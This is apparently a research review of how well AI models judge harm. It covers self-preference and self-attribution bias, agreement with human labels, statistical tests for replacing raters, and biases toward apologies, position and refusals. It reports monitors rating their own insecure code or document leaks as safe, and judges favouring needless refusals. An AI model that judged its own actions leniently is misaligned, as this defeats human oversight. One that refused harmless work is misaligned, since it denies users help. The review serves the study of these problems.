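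HealthBench is closer to harm labeling, and the results there are worrying. Judges were more lenient toward their own responses on negative criteria, which describe something a response should not do, and on whether a response had properly referred an emergency. Self-preference shifted some models' overall scores by as much as 10 points. However, this part of the study treated the majority verdict of five AI judges as correct, so the ratios measure how far judges departed from other models' verdicts, not from doctors'.

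There is less evidence on harm labels, and it is mixed. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues report that the child-safety judges were modestly lenient towards models from their own families. Claude Opus 4.6 supplies 70% of the panel's score, and the two Claude models had the lowest failure rates, so leniency could explain some of their lead. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, reports no sign of family bias. Its two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, agreed on whether a turn was harmful 60% of the time when the counsellor was an OpenAI model and 62% when it was a Google model. This is weak evidence against bias, because an agreement rate does not show which judge was more lenient, and a modest bias could easily go unnoticed when the judges disagree this often.

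### Where the model sees its own text

The format of the conversation may affect a model's ratings more than authorship does. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the same code or action presented in different ways. In the baseline, a user showed it to the model in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared in the conversation as something the model had just written or done.

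Models rated the same content as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, they became five times more likely to approve insecure code that hidden instructions had led them to write. In a simulated email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Ratings shifted in the opposite direction five to ten times less often. Letting a model reason more did not consistently help.

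The bias was strongest for bad work, which is where a critic is needed. When a model rated code in a new conversation, it gave a randomly chosen correct piece a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated its code in the same response that produced it. The bias mostly disappeared when the code placed in the model's turn came from another model, so a developer who tests a self-monitor on a fixed set of examples could easily miss it.

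Telling a model in words that it wrote something had little effect by comparison, usually under half a point out of 10. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that such labels matter, but the effect it measured was also fairly small. Its ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rated sets of story elements that models had picked from a common list, so judges could not recognise the author by writing style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion. With labels, all ten judges scored "your own selection" higher than one by "another language model", whoever had really made it. The average difference was about 0.4 points on a seven-point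 scale, not far from what Khullar and colleagues considered small.

Constitutional AI requests the critique directly after the chatbot's reply, in the same conversation, which is the format in which models are prone to judge their own output leniently. The instruction to find harm probably offsets some of this leniency, but a neutral question such as "was that safe?" would not. A developer can easily remedy this by copying the reply into a new conversation. A chart in an online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias* shows that models were hardly more lenient towards their own code than towards other models' code when nothing indicated where the code came from.

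### When a mediocre critic helps

Whether these weaknesses matter depends on how harmful the model is to begin with. Suppose only 20% of a chatbot's replies to red-team prompts are harmless, and that revision repairs half of the harmful ones and spoils a tenth of the harmless ones. By the accounting used earlier for reasoning, the harmless share afterwards is:

0.2 × (1 − 0.1) + (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.58

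The harmless share almost triples, even though the reviser fails on half of the harmful replies. If 95% of replies were harmless at the start, the same reviser would lower that share to 88%. The starting share at which revision makes no difference is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

These rates are invented, and asking a model to remove harm may rarely make a harmless reply dangerous. The damage is probably more often a needless refusal or a lecture. The fall in helpfulness scores in Constitutional AI suggests this, and Chacón Menke and Phan had to word their request carefully to stop models from flagging and changing harmless answers. A developer who wants replies to be both harmless and useful should count needless refusals and lectures as spoiled replies too.

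A critic that recognises harm can limit the damage by deciding which replies need revision. Suppose it flags 80% of the bad replies and 10% of the good ones, and only flagged replies go to the same reviser. The last row of the table shows a more lenient critic, which flags only 40% of the bad replies but still 10% of the good ones.

| Share of good replies after revision | Starting at 20% | Starting at 95% |
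| --- | --- | --- |
| Revise every reply | 58% | 88% |
| Revise only what the critic flags | 51.8% | 96.05% |
| The same, with the lenient critic | 35.8% | 95.05% |

For the mostly harmful chatbot, revising every reply works better than revising only those in which the critic finds a problem. Revising everything is a mistake when the chatbot is mostly safe, and the benefit then depends on how well the critic tells good replies from bad. Nearly all of that benefit disappears if the critic judges its own text leniently.

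## How often AI labels match human labels

A developer can avoid the leniency of self-critique by using a separate judge. The usual way to check the judge's labels is to compare them with human labels. Published results range from worse than a coin flip to slightly better than a typical human rater. Some of this variation reflects improvement in models since 2022, but much of it comes from differences in what the researchers asked, which responses they picked and how they measured agreement.

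### The first comparisons

Lee and colleagues measured "AI labeler alignment", the share of response pairs in which the AI labeler and the human preferred the same response. They treated the response to which the AI gave the higher probability as its choice, so a label of 0.6 to 0.4 counted simply as choosing the first response. They tested 3,000 to 4,000 harmlessness pairs from Anthropic's dataset, using the largest PaLM 2 model and several prompts.

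| Agreement with human harmlessness labels | No worked examples | One | Two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short instruction | 69.4% | 71.7% | 72.1% |
| Detailed instruction | 70.1% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Short instruction, written reasoning | 70.6% | – | – |
| Detailed instruction, written reasoning | 70.1% | 69.9% | 69.2% |

A coin flip would match the human choice half the time, so the best score, 72.1%, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.44. The scores in the table span less than three percentage points, which suggests that better prompting alone would not have eliminated the disagreement. Worked examples helped with harmlessness when the labeler answered directly, but not with summaries or helpfulness.

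The 72% agreement on harm is hard to judge because Lee and colleagues don't estimate how often people agree with one another about harm. For summaries, they could compare their labeler's best score of 78% with an estimate that people agree 73% to 77% of the time. The closest figure for harm is the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, which also covered helpfulness.

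Lee and colleagues averaged the labeler's probabilities over both orders of each pair to correct for position bias, which can leave only a weak label. Suppose a labeler gives response A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first but only 0.3 when A comes second. The average is 0.55, which only slightly favors A.

Position bias was much worse in small models. When the order of two summaries was swapped, the smallest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times for 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the largest. In those pairs, the smallest model nearly always chose the second position, and the largest nearly always chose the first. Agreement with people on summaries also fell as models got smaller, from 78.0% for the largest to 73.8% for a smaller one and 62.7% for the smallest. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the size comparison for harmlessness, so the drop there may differ.

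### AI labels that did worse than chance

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the labeling step of Constitutional AI with two much weaker labelers, versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 30 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each labeler compared pairs of its own responses using the 16 principles from Constitutional AI, without worked examples. The researchers trained a preference model on each set of labels and tested it on 2,000 pairs that Anthropic's crowdworkers had labeled for harmlessness.

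The preference model agreed with the crowdworkers on 35.6% of pairs when the smaller LLaMA supplied the labels and 45.7% when the larger one did. Random guessing on 2,000 pairs would rarely land more than about two points from 50%, so chance cannot explain either result. With the smaller LLaMA's labels, the preference model systematically but only slightly favored the response humans rejected, giving the human choice an average probability of 0.492. The same method worked for helpfulness, with agreement of 60.6% and 66.2%.

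Yang, Klein and colleagues offer several explanations. Many of the principles ask for helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and the two can conflict. A small model asked which response is "less harmful" may also react to the word "harmful" and pick the worse one. The human labels may contain errors or biases of their own. The researchers also point out that Bai and colleagues had needed both worked examples and a model well above 10 billion parameters to beat chance on harm. When they added the worked examples from Constitutional AI, they found the same pattern:

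| Agreement with human harmlessness labels | 7B labeler | 30B labeler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI labels, no worked examples | 35.6% | 45.7% |
| AI labels, with worked examples | 40.6% | 57.0% |
| Contrasting prompts | 52.4% | 55.9% |

The last row is the researchers' own method, which uses no labeler. The model writes one response under a prompt asking for an ethical answer and another under a prompt asking for an unethical one, and the first automatically counts as better. This avoids pairs that are too close to call. In one such pair, a user wanted to make a damaging claim about someone and both responses helped, yet the 7B labeler gave one of them a probability of 0.577, a stronger preference than it showed for most pairs.

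A taste for evasive responses in the human labels may have contributed too. This is an inference that Yang, Klein and colleagues do not draw themselves. Anthropic's labels usually favoured refusals. An AI labeler that followed principles about being helpful, or about not being preachy, would sometimes prefer an engaged answer, and would then disagree with the workers in a consistent direction. The 30B labeler with worked examples fits this account. It produced the preference model that agreed with the workers most often, and the chatbot trained on its labels gave nearly the same evasive reply to almost everything, including a user who mentioned having flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta. (The researchers suspect the worked examples, which dealt only with harm.)

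The labelers' weakness explains more of their disagreement with the workers than evasiveness does. Lee and colleagues used pairs from the same Anthropic collection, and their much larger labeler, which had been trained to follow instructions, reached 69.4% agreement without worked examples. Evasiveness can't be the main explanation, because a larger model should follow the principles more closely and so disagree with the workers more, yet the 30B labeler disagreed less.

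### Recent checks on AI judges

Four validations from 2025 and 2026 show how much test design matters. In *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash rated the reasoning and final answers of 15 models, including their own, on 20 safety principles, from physical harm to intellectual property. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide whether responses to dangerous requests gave useful help. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), three large models ranked the responses of three small ones by harmfulness. Piot and colleagues, whose figures on human agreement about hate speech appeared earlier, also had three small models label the same posts.

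| Validation | Task | Items | Human labels | Judge and humans | Humans with each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li, Hou and colleagues | Score 1–5 on each of 20 principles | 80 | Three raters | Correlation 0.82, kappa 0.74 (final answers) | Correlation 0.78, kappa 0.68 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Does the response help with harm? | 185 | One rater | Kappa 0.86 | – |
| Atil and colleagues | Rank three responses by harm | 984 | Consensus of two students | Overlap 0.53 to 0.60 | Overlap 0.66 (students and experts, 85 items) |
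| Piot and colleagues | Is the post hate speech? | 9,133 to 20,109 per collection | Majority of three | Kappa 0.30 to 0.34 for the best model, about 0 for the others | Kappa 0.50 to 0.78 |

The most impressive claim, in the first row, is that judges agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. The same was true of the models' reasoning, with a correlation of 0.80 between judges and people and 0.74 between people. This is plausible, since a judge can track the majority view without sharing any one rater's quirks. But the test was easier than it looks. Each of the 80 items is scored on all 20 principles, giving 1,600 scores, and most principles have nothing to do with most items. If a response explains how to poison food, a person and a judge can both easily give it the lowest score for election interference. Such matches raise the agreement rate, and they can raise the correlation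 too, because seeing which principle applies is easier than deciding how badly a response violates it.

Li, Hou and colleagues also chose the items to cover several types of failure, which they defined using the judges' own scores. They report no margin of error, so a 0.04 lead in correlation on so few items could be chance.

The kappa of 0.86 in the second row comes from a single annotator, who labeled the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Agreement stayed fairly high across languages, with kappas of 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for a mixture of the two. With only one annotator, there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed.

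The researchers also compared Claude with a second judge, GPT-4o, on 250 other responses. The two agreed 95.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.67. One judge flagged 21 responses as unsafe and the other flagged 19. The agreement rate implies that both flagged the same 14, little more than half of the 26 responses flagged by at least one judge.

Part of the difference between 0.86 and 0.67 may come from the choice of responses. For the human check, Zhou and colleagues deliberately included extra unsafe responses. This is sensible, because otherwise the annotator would have seen very few, but it also tends to raise kappa. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Its results depend heavily on how common harm is in the sample:

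| Harmful share of the sample | Agreement rate | Kappa | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 94.0% | 0.88 | 98% |
| 5% | 97.6% | 0.78 | 70% |
| 1% | 97.9% | 0.46 | 31% |

A developer who validates this judge on a balanced sample and then runs the same judge on ordinary traffic, where perhaps 1% of responses are harmful, would find that most of its flags are wrong. To predict its performance on that traffic, the developer needs its miss and false-alarm rates and an estimate of how common harm is there.

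### Ranking responses by harm

Atil and colleagues set a harder task. Seventeen pairs of graduate students gave prompts from Anthropic's data to three small models and ranked the three responses by how harmful they were, marking harmless ones 0. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then ranked the same responses. The students rated 49% to 61% of the small models' responses harmful, so the judges often had to compare several harmful responses. A judge can do this badly even if it is good at telling harmful responses from safe ones.

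The researchers measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which compares the top item in two rankings, then the top two, and so on. Scores run from 0 to 1 but are not corrected for chance, and even two unrelated rankings of only three responses will overlap somewhat. An overlap of 0.60 is therefore not comparable with a kappa of 0.60.

In this experiment, the three AI judges' rankings resembled one another (0.70 to 0.79) more than they resembled the students' (0.53 to 0.60), although each judge came from a different company. A developer who treated agreement between the judges as a sign of accuracy would have been misled. All three also found harm less often than the students did.

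Atil and colleagues conclude that models are not yet on a par with people. Their results support this better for some models than for others. On the 85 prompts that two experts also ranked, Claude's overlap with the students was 0.67, about the same as the experts' overlap with the students (0.66). Claude's overlap with the experts was lower, at 0.57. Because each pair of students agreed on a single ranking, we can't tell from the data how much two students would have differed.

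### Poor labels and correct rankings

Piot and colleagues tested small models that were compressed to save memory. They gave the models no definition of hate speech and allowed a one-word answer. The best model, Mistral Nemo, agreed only modestly with the human majority. Its errors were mainly false alarms, with 7,175 of them and 620 misses in one English collection.

The very low kappas for the other two models may be unreliable. In the same English collection, Llama 3.1 reportedly missed 2,794 hateful posts and raised 691 false alarms. Given the collection's size and share of hate speech, those counts imply a kappa of about 0.54, which is inconsistent with the reported 0.03.

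Piot and colleagues then tested whether such labels could still rank classifiers, which are programs that detect hate speech. They simulated classifiers of varying quality by reversing a random share of the human majority labels. They then ranked the classifiers twice, first by their scores against the human labels and then by their scores against the AI labels. With Nemo's labels, the two rankings were almost identical in all three collections (Kendall's tau was at least 0.949, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite orders).

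A little algebra explains how poor labels can do this. Suppose a judge matches the human label on a share a of posts, and a classifier gets a random share p of posts wrong. The classifier and the judge give the same label when both are right or both are wrong:

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = a − p(2a − 1)

If a is 0.6, a perfect classifier scores 60%, one with 10% errors scores 58%, and one with 20% errors scores 56%. These scores are far too low, but they rank the classifiers correctly, and with thousands of posts even small differences are reliable. If a is below 0.5, the ranking reverses. The researchers used a different score for their classifiers, but a similar reversal seems to have happened with DeepSeek's labels on one collection, where kappa was slightly negative and tau was −0.75.

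The algebra depends on the classifiers' errors being random, as they were in this experiment. Real classifiers make systematic errors. If a classifier and a judge both miss hostility towards the same group, the judge will count those misses as correct and may rank the classifier above a better one. The experiment is good evidence that labels can be wrong about many individual posts and still be informative about a whole system. It is much weaker evidence that a judge can rank real chatbots by safety, since developers often train those chatbots on similar data or on labels from similar models.

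### A test for replacing a human rater

None of these figures settles whether a judge is good enough to replace a person, because no fixed kappa or agreement rate can. A kappa of 0.6 would be poor if people reached 0.9 with one another and excellent if they reached 0.4. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with people into a statistical test. It needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items that all of them have labeled. It works as follows:

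1. Set one rater aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the rater set aside.
2. Count how often the judge did at least as well as that rater, and how often the rater did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the rater's rate minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
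4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests at once.
5. Accept the judge if it beats at least half of the raters.

The choice of allowance can decide the result. Suppose three people label 100 responses and the researcher sets aside the first person's labels. The judge matches the other two people better on 20 responses, the first person matches them better on 10, and the remaining 70 are ties. The judge therefore does at least as well as the first person on 90% of responses, and the first person does at least as well as the judge on 80%. With an allowance of 10 points, the judge's 90% has to be significantly higher than 70%, and it clearly is. With no allowance, it has to be significantly higher than 80%, and after the correction in step 4 it isn't.

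Calderon and colleagues ran the test on six models using ten datasets, ranging from restaurant reviews to photographs of skin lesions. Commercial models such as GPT-4o passed it on eight of the datasets.

When harm is rare, the basic form of the test can pass a judge that detects none of it. Suppose 5 of 100 responses are harmful, all three raters catch all five, and each rater also wrongly flags two safe responses that the others don't. A judge that labels everything safe does worse than each rater on the five harmful responses and better on that rater's two false alarms. The judge therefore does at least as well as the rater on 95% of responses, while the rater does at least as well as the judge on 98%. With an allowance of 10 percentage points, the judge passes against all three raters. Calderon and colleagues discuss a modification to deal with uneven labels. Anyone who uses the test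 on rare harms will need that modification or a much smaller allowance.

A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by using chance-corrected agreement. It draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the panel before and after, repeating this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if the swap doesn't lower alpha by more than a small margin. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by at most a tenth for a panel of the standard size, so if the human alpha is 0.70, the mixed panel needs at least 0.67. In the example above, the human alpha is about 0.69. Swapping in the judge that calls everything safe lowers it to about 0.33, so that judge fails.

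This version also works when different people label different items, as they do on most crowdwork platforms. Omar and colleagues applied it to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. Success depended mainly on the task, so a judge that passes on one kind of harm may fail on another, and switching to a more capable model will not necessarily help.

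Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little agreement for a judge to preserve. The psychiatrists who rated whether chatbots were clear about their limits had an alpha of −0.20, so no judge could meaningfully pass or fail on that scale. Omar and colleagues also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, and they suggest running the test separately for each group whose views matter.

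Few of the validations described here allow either test. Zhou and colleagues had one annotator, and Atil and colleagues had one consensus ranking for each prompt. Li, Hou and colleagues had three raters and enough items to run one, but they report only correlations, kappas and exact matches. The hate speech models would presumably fail, since even the best agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another.

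### How many human labels a judge can save

An AI judge that can't replace people may still reduce the number of labels they have to supply. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a chatbot gives harmful responses. The judge labels a very large set and flags 8% of it. People label a small random sample, in which they flag 5% and the judge flags 7%. Because the judge's rate in the sample is two points too high, the developer subtracts two points from 8% and estimates a harm rate of 6%. This is one of several statistical methods for correcting estimates based on AI labels.

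The saving depends on how closely the judge's labels track the human ones. If the developer gives the judge's labels the best possible weight in the correction, then for the same precision:

human labels needed with the judge = human labels needed without it × (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels. It equals kappa when the two flag the same share of responses. Because r is squared, a mediocre judge saves very little:

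| Correlation with human labels | Human labels saved |
| --- | --- |
| 0.16 | 3% |
| 0.67 | 45% |
| 0.74 | 55% |
| 0.86 | 74% |

The first row shows the judge from the start of this report, which agreed with people on 92 of 100 responses but found only one of the five harmful ones. With this judge, someone who needed 1,000 human labels would still need about 975.

There is also a limit for judges that look accurate only because harm is rare. If 5% of responses are harmful, a judge that calls everything safe is right 95% of the time and saves no labels. A real judge with the same 95% accuracy can do better, but not by much. In the best case, it flags every harmful response and makes all its mistakes as false alarms. Out of 1,000 responses, it would flag 100, of which 50 are harmful. If q is the harmful share, the saving is then:

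r² = (1 − 2q) / (2(1 − q))

For q = 5% this is 47%, and it stays below 50% however rare harm becomes. So a judge no more accurate than one that labels everything safe saves fewer than half of the human labels.

This result assumes that both labels are yes or no, that the judge does better than chance, that the human sample is random, and that the human labels are correct. It also assumes that the judge's labels are free. A developer who only wants to know which of two chatbots is safer, or who wants labels for training, would need a different calculation.

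The limit gets harder to overcome as chatbots improve. When a fifth of responses are harmful, a judge must be more than 80% accurate to halve the number of human labels needed. Claude Mythos 5 responds harmlessly to about 97% of harmful requests, so a judge would have to agree with people on more than 97% of its responses to achieve the same saving.

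## Errors that follow surface cues and refusals

An AI judge can agree with people for the wrong reason. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so the safe responses in a typical labeled set are more likely to contain an apology. Suppose people label 100 pairs of responses, and in 80 of them only the safer response says "sorry". A program that searched for that word would match people on at least 80% of pairs, but it would also approve a dangerous answer that began with "sorry". Researchers can't distinguish this program from a judge that recognises harm by the agreement rate alone, but they can by rewording a response without changing its content and checking whether the verdict changes.

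### Eleven judges and an irrelevant apology

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Hongyu Chen and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant of the AI company Cohere tested 11 judges in this way. The judges were larger and smaller models from five families, all released by mid-2024. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts, and trained annotators chose the safer response in each of 2,303 pairs. Half of the pairs (1,152) concerned child sexual abuse material. The rest covered sexually explicit content (484), toxicity (428), misinformation (131) and self-harm (108).

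The researchers altered responses in five ways. They added an apology, an invented source or a closing offer of further help, reworded the response at greater length, or swapped the order of the pair. They then ran two tests:

- In the tie test, the judge compares a response with an altered copy of itself. The right answer is a tie. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the altered copy wins minus the percentage in which it loses.
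- In the win-rate test, the judge compares responses from two different chatbots. The researchers alter all of one chatbot's responses and measure how many percentage points its win rate moves.

The table lists the judges by how often they agreed with the human annotators. A positive number for position means the judge favoured the response shown first.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Apology, tie test | Apology, win rate | Invented source, win rate | Position, win rate |
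| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 | 0 | +18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | +46 | +4 | 0 | −16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | +76 | +12 | −5 | −23 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | +83 | +13 | −7 | −15 |
| Mistral Large | 68% | +39 | +1 | −5 | −12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 | −3 | −4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | +48 | +12 | −1 | +4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | +67 | +10 | −5 | −29 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 65% | +40 | +5 | −5 | −1 |
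| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 | −1 | +13 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 | −8 | 0 |

GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy as safer at least 97% of the time, even though it could have called a tie. Eight other judges favored apologies by 39 points or more, while Command R leaned strongly against them. The effect was much smaller when the judges compared two different chatbots, presumably because real differences between the responses usually determined the choice. But a 15-point shift is still enough to raise a chatbot from a losing 45% of the votes to a winning 60%.

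Position had the largest effect in the win-rate test, at up to 29 points. A developer can remove most of this bias from a chatbot's overall score by running every pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did. This doubles the number of comparisons, and it doesn't show which response is safer in the pairs where position decided the verdict.

One test also isn't enough to measure position bias. Command R favoured the second response by 36 points in the tie test but showed no position bias in the win-rate test. Claude 3 Haiku's bias was only 11 points in the tie test.

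Citing an invented source never raised a chatbot's win rate and lowered it by up to 8 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant count this drop as an error because they treat the source as irrelevant to safety. That is debatable, since a fake citation arguably makes misinformation worse, and a judge could be right to mark it down.

The offer of further help and the longer wording each changed win rates by no more than about 2 points. The length result is surprising because earlier researchers found that judges rating general quality prefer longer responses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that the longer responses in that work may also have contained more information, while their own were meant to say the same thing in more words.

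The tests assume that people would ignore these changes, but the researchers did not ask annotators to label the altered responses. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) provides some support for the assumption. When a model rewrote responses in several styles, human judgments barely changed. One style made the AI judges slightly more accurate, and another made them less accurate.

These weaknesses have become less common but have not disappeared. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested eight judges, most of them newer, and found that added wording barely affected most of them but clearly affected a few. They also found that instructing judges to grade only content helped. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) still found several kinds of severe bias in judges that rate general quality, including strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

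### Agreement with people did not predict robustness

Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement with people and was the least affected by apologies. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement, yet it preferred the apologetic copy by 66 points. Across the judges in the table, agreement with people has a correlation of about 0.15 with the size of the apology effect on win rates and about 0.48 with the size of the position effect. Judges that agreed more with people therefore tended to show more position bias, although with only 11 judges this could be chance.

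Larger models usually agreed with people more than smaller ones from the same family did, but they were not reliably more robust. In the win-rate test, the smaller models had less position bias than the larger ones in the Llama, Command R and Mistral families, but more in the Claude and GPT-4 families. A judge's size and its agreement with people are therefore poor guides to how easily wording could sway it.

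Judges generally did best on child sexual abuse material, which made up half of the data, so their overall agreement rates are higher than they would be with an even mix of harms.

Annotators also had a detailed rubric and many examples that the judges lacked. When two responses were equally safe, annotators were encouraged to choose the one of higher quality, while the judges were told to answer "tie". Some of the disagreement may therefore come from these differences in instructions rather than from a failure to recognise harm.

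### Panels of judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into panels that decided by majority vote. A panel of the smaller models agreed with people 70% of the time, though no member did better than 69% alone. A panel of the larger models reached 71%, the same as the best single judge.

The most robust panel combined Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Command R Plus. The researchers chose the first two partly because those models leaned towards opposite positions. The panel was much less sensitive to wording and order than most single judges, but apologies and position still affected its judgments.

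The table suggests that apologies remained a problem because two of the three members strongly preferred the apologetic copy in the tie test and could outvote Command R Plus. Majority voting reduces random errors and can cancel opposite biases, but it preserves a bias that most members share. The researchers chose the panel's members using results from the same tests, so its advantage would probably be smaller on new data.

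### Users like ethical refusals less than AI judges do

AI judges that prefer apologies may also give too much credit to refusals. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared AI judges with users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better response. The data cover 49,938 pairs of responses, each to a single prompt.

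Pasch used a classifier to find two kinds of refusal. In an ethical refusal, the chatbot declines because the request is harmful, illegal or inappropriate. In a technical refusal, it says it lacks some ability or information, such as today's news. The classifier was trained on 3,500 responses that Pasch labeled by hand, and it was right about 88% of the time. It found 2,655 ethical refusals and 3,202 technical ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then judged the same pairs of responses that users had voted on.

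| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answers, win rate | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Ethical refusals, win rate | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical refusals, win rate | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Ethical refusals, win rate without ties | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals, win rate without ties | 26% | 31% | 27% |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often with GPT-4o as with users. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because users called far more ties than the AI judges did, which lowers the users' win rates for every kind of response. The last two rows remove the ties, using Pasch's published percentages. The judges are still more than twice as favourable to ethical refusals as users are, but users and both judges are fairly close on technical refusals, so the judges don't seem to favour refusals in general.

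Pasch also adjusted for the length of each response, its similarity to the prompt, and whether the competing response was a refusal. Compared with an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal lowered the win rate by 32 percentage points when users judged, 12 when GPT-4o judged and 23 when Llama judged. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama. Pasch suspects that developers' safety training makes AI judges rate ethical refusals more highly, but the data cannot establish the cause.

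Newer chatbots may refuse less often, which would leave judges fewer refusals to overrate. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat neutral encyclopedia text about hundreds of social issues. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic.

### What users and safety raters are judging

Pasch takes no position on whether users or AI judges are right about refusals. Both were choosing the better response, not the safer one. If the aim is to predict what users like, the judges are wrong where they disagree with users. They are not necessarily wrong about harm, because users voting on a chat usually want an answer and can be annoyed by a refusal that protects someone else. A trained safety rater has to consider that other person.

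The best evidence for this distinction comes from Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They gave 480 people a question to ask a chatbot and a motive for asking it, then had them rate the response. One question asked for classic jokes, either to fill a light-hearted book or to find material that could be used to offend people. Participants preferred a full answer whether their motive was benign or malicious. They were only playing a role, but a person who prefers compliance with a malicious request is clearly not judging harm.

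Users' behaviour also suggests that they dislike refusals, though less consistently than their votes do. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used chat logs to compare similar prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Thirteen comparisons were precise enough to be useful. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, and the other six found no clear effect. These figures measure how much refusals put users off, which a company will care about, but a refusal may be the right response even if the user leaves.

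People can also favour refusals when asked only about harm, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did when they picked the more harmful of two replies. A fair test of AI harm labels would ask trained raters and AI judges the same question. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant came closer to this than Pasch, but their annotators still had more guidance than their AI judges.

### Needless refusals of harmless requests

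A judge that rates refusing a harmless request as safer than giving a harmless answer misjudges harm, because the refusal protects nobody. Many of the refusals in Pasch's data may have been needless. In a companion study, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, and 70% of them were not flagged as unsafe. Some of these were requests for light-hearted jokes or ways to cheat in video games. Ethical refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones, so users were slightly more accepting of refusals when the danger was clear.

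But Pasch does not compare the AI judges' verdicts on flagged and unflagged prompts. Flagged prompts account for 30% of the ethical refusals, and GPT-4o gave the win to 31% of all ethical refusals. Almost all of those wins could have been on flagged prompts, where the refusal may well have been the better response. Such an extreme split is unlikely, but because it is possible, the overall gap does not establish a preference for needless refusals.

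*RewardBench* (2024) tests for that preference more directly. It includes 250 harmless prompts that might provoke a refusal, and for each one a reward model should score an answer higher than a refusal. Another 154 prompts call for a refusal, so a model that always scores refusals higher, or always scores answers higher, will fail one of the two sets. Open reward models varied widely in how they scored these answers and refusals.

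Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models, including GPT-4o acting as a judge, and also found no uniform preference for needless refusals. On questions that looked harmless, most of the models favoured compliance when the user's motive was benign and refusal when it was malicious. On questions that looked dangerous, two models gave full compliance the highest score whatever the motive.

A more consistent problem was that the reward models undervalued partial answers, which give general information but leave out the details someone could act on. Users preferred these to any kind of open refusal. A partial answer can be as safe as a flat refusal, and in those cases preferring the refusal does not reflect a difference in harm.

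AI labels do not have to push a chatbot towards caution, because a developer can change what the judge rewards. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training in which GPT-5 mini judges whether a chatbot has refused a harmless prompt. These verdicts make up half of the reward and discourage refusals.

Such training requires a judge that can tell whether a response is a refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a safety judge based on Llama 3.3 70B was right about 118 of 120 test responses. But it agreed only moderately with people about which responses to harmless prompts were refusals (kappa = 0.48). It counted vague alternatives as compliance, so it missed some needless refusals. With a prompt written to detect refusals, the same model reached a kappa of 0.81.

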